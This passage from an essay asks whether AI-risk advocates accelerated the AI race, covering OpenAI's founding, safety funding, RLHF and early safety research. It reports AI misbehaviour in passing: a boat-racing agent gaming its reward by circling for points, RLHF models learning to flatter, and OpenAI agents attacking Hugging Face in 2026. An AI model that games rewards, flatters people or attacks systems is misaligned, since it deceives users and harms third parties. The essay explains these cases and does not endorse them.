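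The dates both support and complicate Byrnes's distinction. DeepMind began in 2010, so a plan from 2013 can't have inspired it, although MIRI had had similar ambitions since 2000. According to an article that Dai cites, Legg first heard about AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, but Legg himself has credited Kurzweil's book. Yudkowsky was still urging people to build superintelligence quickly in 2000, so even if the article is right, the talk would have encouraged Legg to build AGI rather than warned him about it. The introduction Yudkowsky made to Thiel in 2010 came after he had changed his aim, so it is a better example of a worried person speeding up the technology.

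Dai's claim about pausing is weaker. Joy called for relinquishment in a famous magazine article in 2000, years before the plan Dai criticises, and no strong movement followed. A pause was hard to promote in 2013, when AI was still poor at most things people do. There is better testimony that MIRI crowded out work on enhancing human intelligence. One commenter remembered suggesting that someone fund such work and being told that MIRI was surely doing it already, which it wasn't. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about building AI discouraged others too, but admits to having no direct evidence.

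Farrell gives the prophets a larger role. He writes that "rationalists and longtermists", members of the communities around Yudkowsky and Bostrom, founded OpenAI and persuaded rich people to support it. This doesn't fit the emails well, because the company began when one rich and well-connected man wrote to another. Farrell is more cautious when he compares the believers to the Calvinists in Max Weber's account of capitalism, whose fear of damnation helped them accumulate capital. He leaves open whether AI's breakthroughs needed a similar faith.

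The main rival explanation for the AI race is commercial competition. Large companies were bidding for Geoffrey Hinton's team in 2012, before OpenAI existed, and would probably have kept competing even if no one had mentioned extinction. But OpenAI popularised the chatbot and its former staff founded Anthropic, so if fear of superintelligence helped create OpenAI, that fear also changed who was racing and probably how fast.

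Donors who feared the dangers of AI also helped fund OpenAI in its early years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, mainly to gain some influence over its approach to safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant was roughly a fifth of the donations OpenAI has said it received. It may have made OpenAI more careful, but it also helped OpenAI survive until Microsoft invested.

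### The safety method that made chatbots sell

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI on people's preferences. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Legg, Dario Amodei and two colleagues described an influential version in 2017. They wanted to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula.

In one experiment, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. From the choices, a second program learned to give each clip a score R, on the assumption that a person would prefer clip A to clip B with the probability

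P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the person is expected to choose A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised to raise its score. It learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which the person made in less than an hour.

The method also worked for language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used almost the same method for ChatGPT, released that November. The training made the model follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, as the method's inventors intended, but it also made the model a product that millions of people liked. This may be the strongest evidence that alignment research sped up the race, because the contribution is technical and doesn't depend on people's memories of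 what inspired them.

It is harder to say how much time Christiano's work on training models with human ratings saved chatbot developers. In 2021 Google researchers made a language model better at following instructions by training it on examples, without human ratings, so another company might have released a good chatbot fairly soon anyway. Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that developers would have found some way to make the models useful, and that researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could build better ones. He was judging his own work, but other companies soon produced chatbots, which supports his first point.

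The method has a flaw that matters for alignment. It rewards a model for what people approve of, which is not always true or good for them, so the model can learn to flatter.

### Alignment without prophets

Machine-learning researchers might have taken up safety without any prophets. The usual evidence for this is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Chris Olah, Christiano and three colleagues published in June 2016. It describes practical problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that nobody told it to avoid, or from covering a mess to make the room look clean. Amodei and his colleagues wrote that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

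But its acknowledgements show that the work wasn't independent of the prophets. Christiano was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme, which Musk had largely funded, and the authors thanked Karnofsky and a researcher at MIRI for comments. The paper also suggests that the prophets did some harm. If serious researchers felt they had to keep their distance from talk of extinction, that talk may have put others off the subject altogether. One reader had called Yudkowsky's approach "batty as hell" in 2008, and most academics would probably have agreed.

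Engineers would have met some alignment problems even without the prophets. In December 2016 OpenAI described an AI it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players. Developers can notice such a fault without a theory of superintelligence, and they have to fix it if they want a working product.

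The break-ins of 2026 created a much stronger reason to study misbehaviour. OpenAI would have needed to explain its agents' attack on Hugging Face even if nobody had heard of Bostrom. But METR was available to investigate because the alignment field already existed. It began as a project within an alignment research centre that Christiano had founded, and its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked on alignment at OpenAI. Without the prophets, companies and governments would probably not have finished building such expertise when the incidents began.

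Whether that head start was worth some acceleration depends on when alignment research is most useful. Legg's 2008 objection implies that researchers learn most once they have a real system to study, and MIRI's disappointing results are consistent with that. If so, a year of research just before superintelligence is far more useful than a year in 2005. At the size McAleese estimated, the field does more work in one year than a staff of ten could do in a century. But it might not have reached that size without the small group that began early. Nobody has measured how much the warnings shortened the time that remains.
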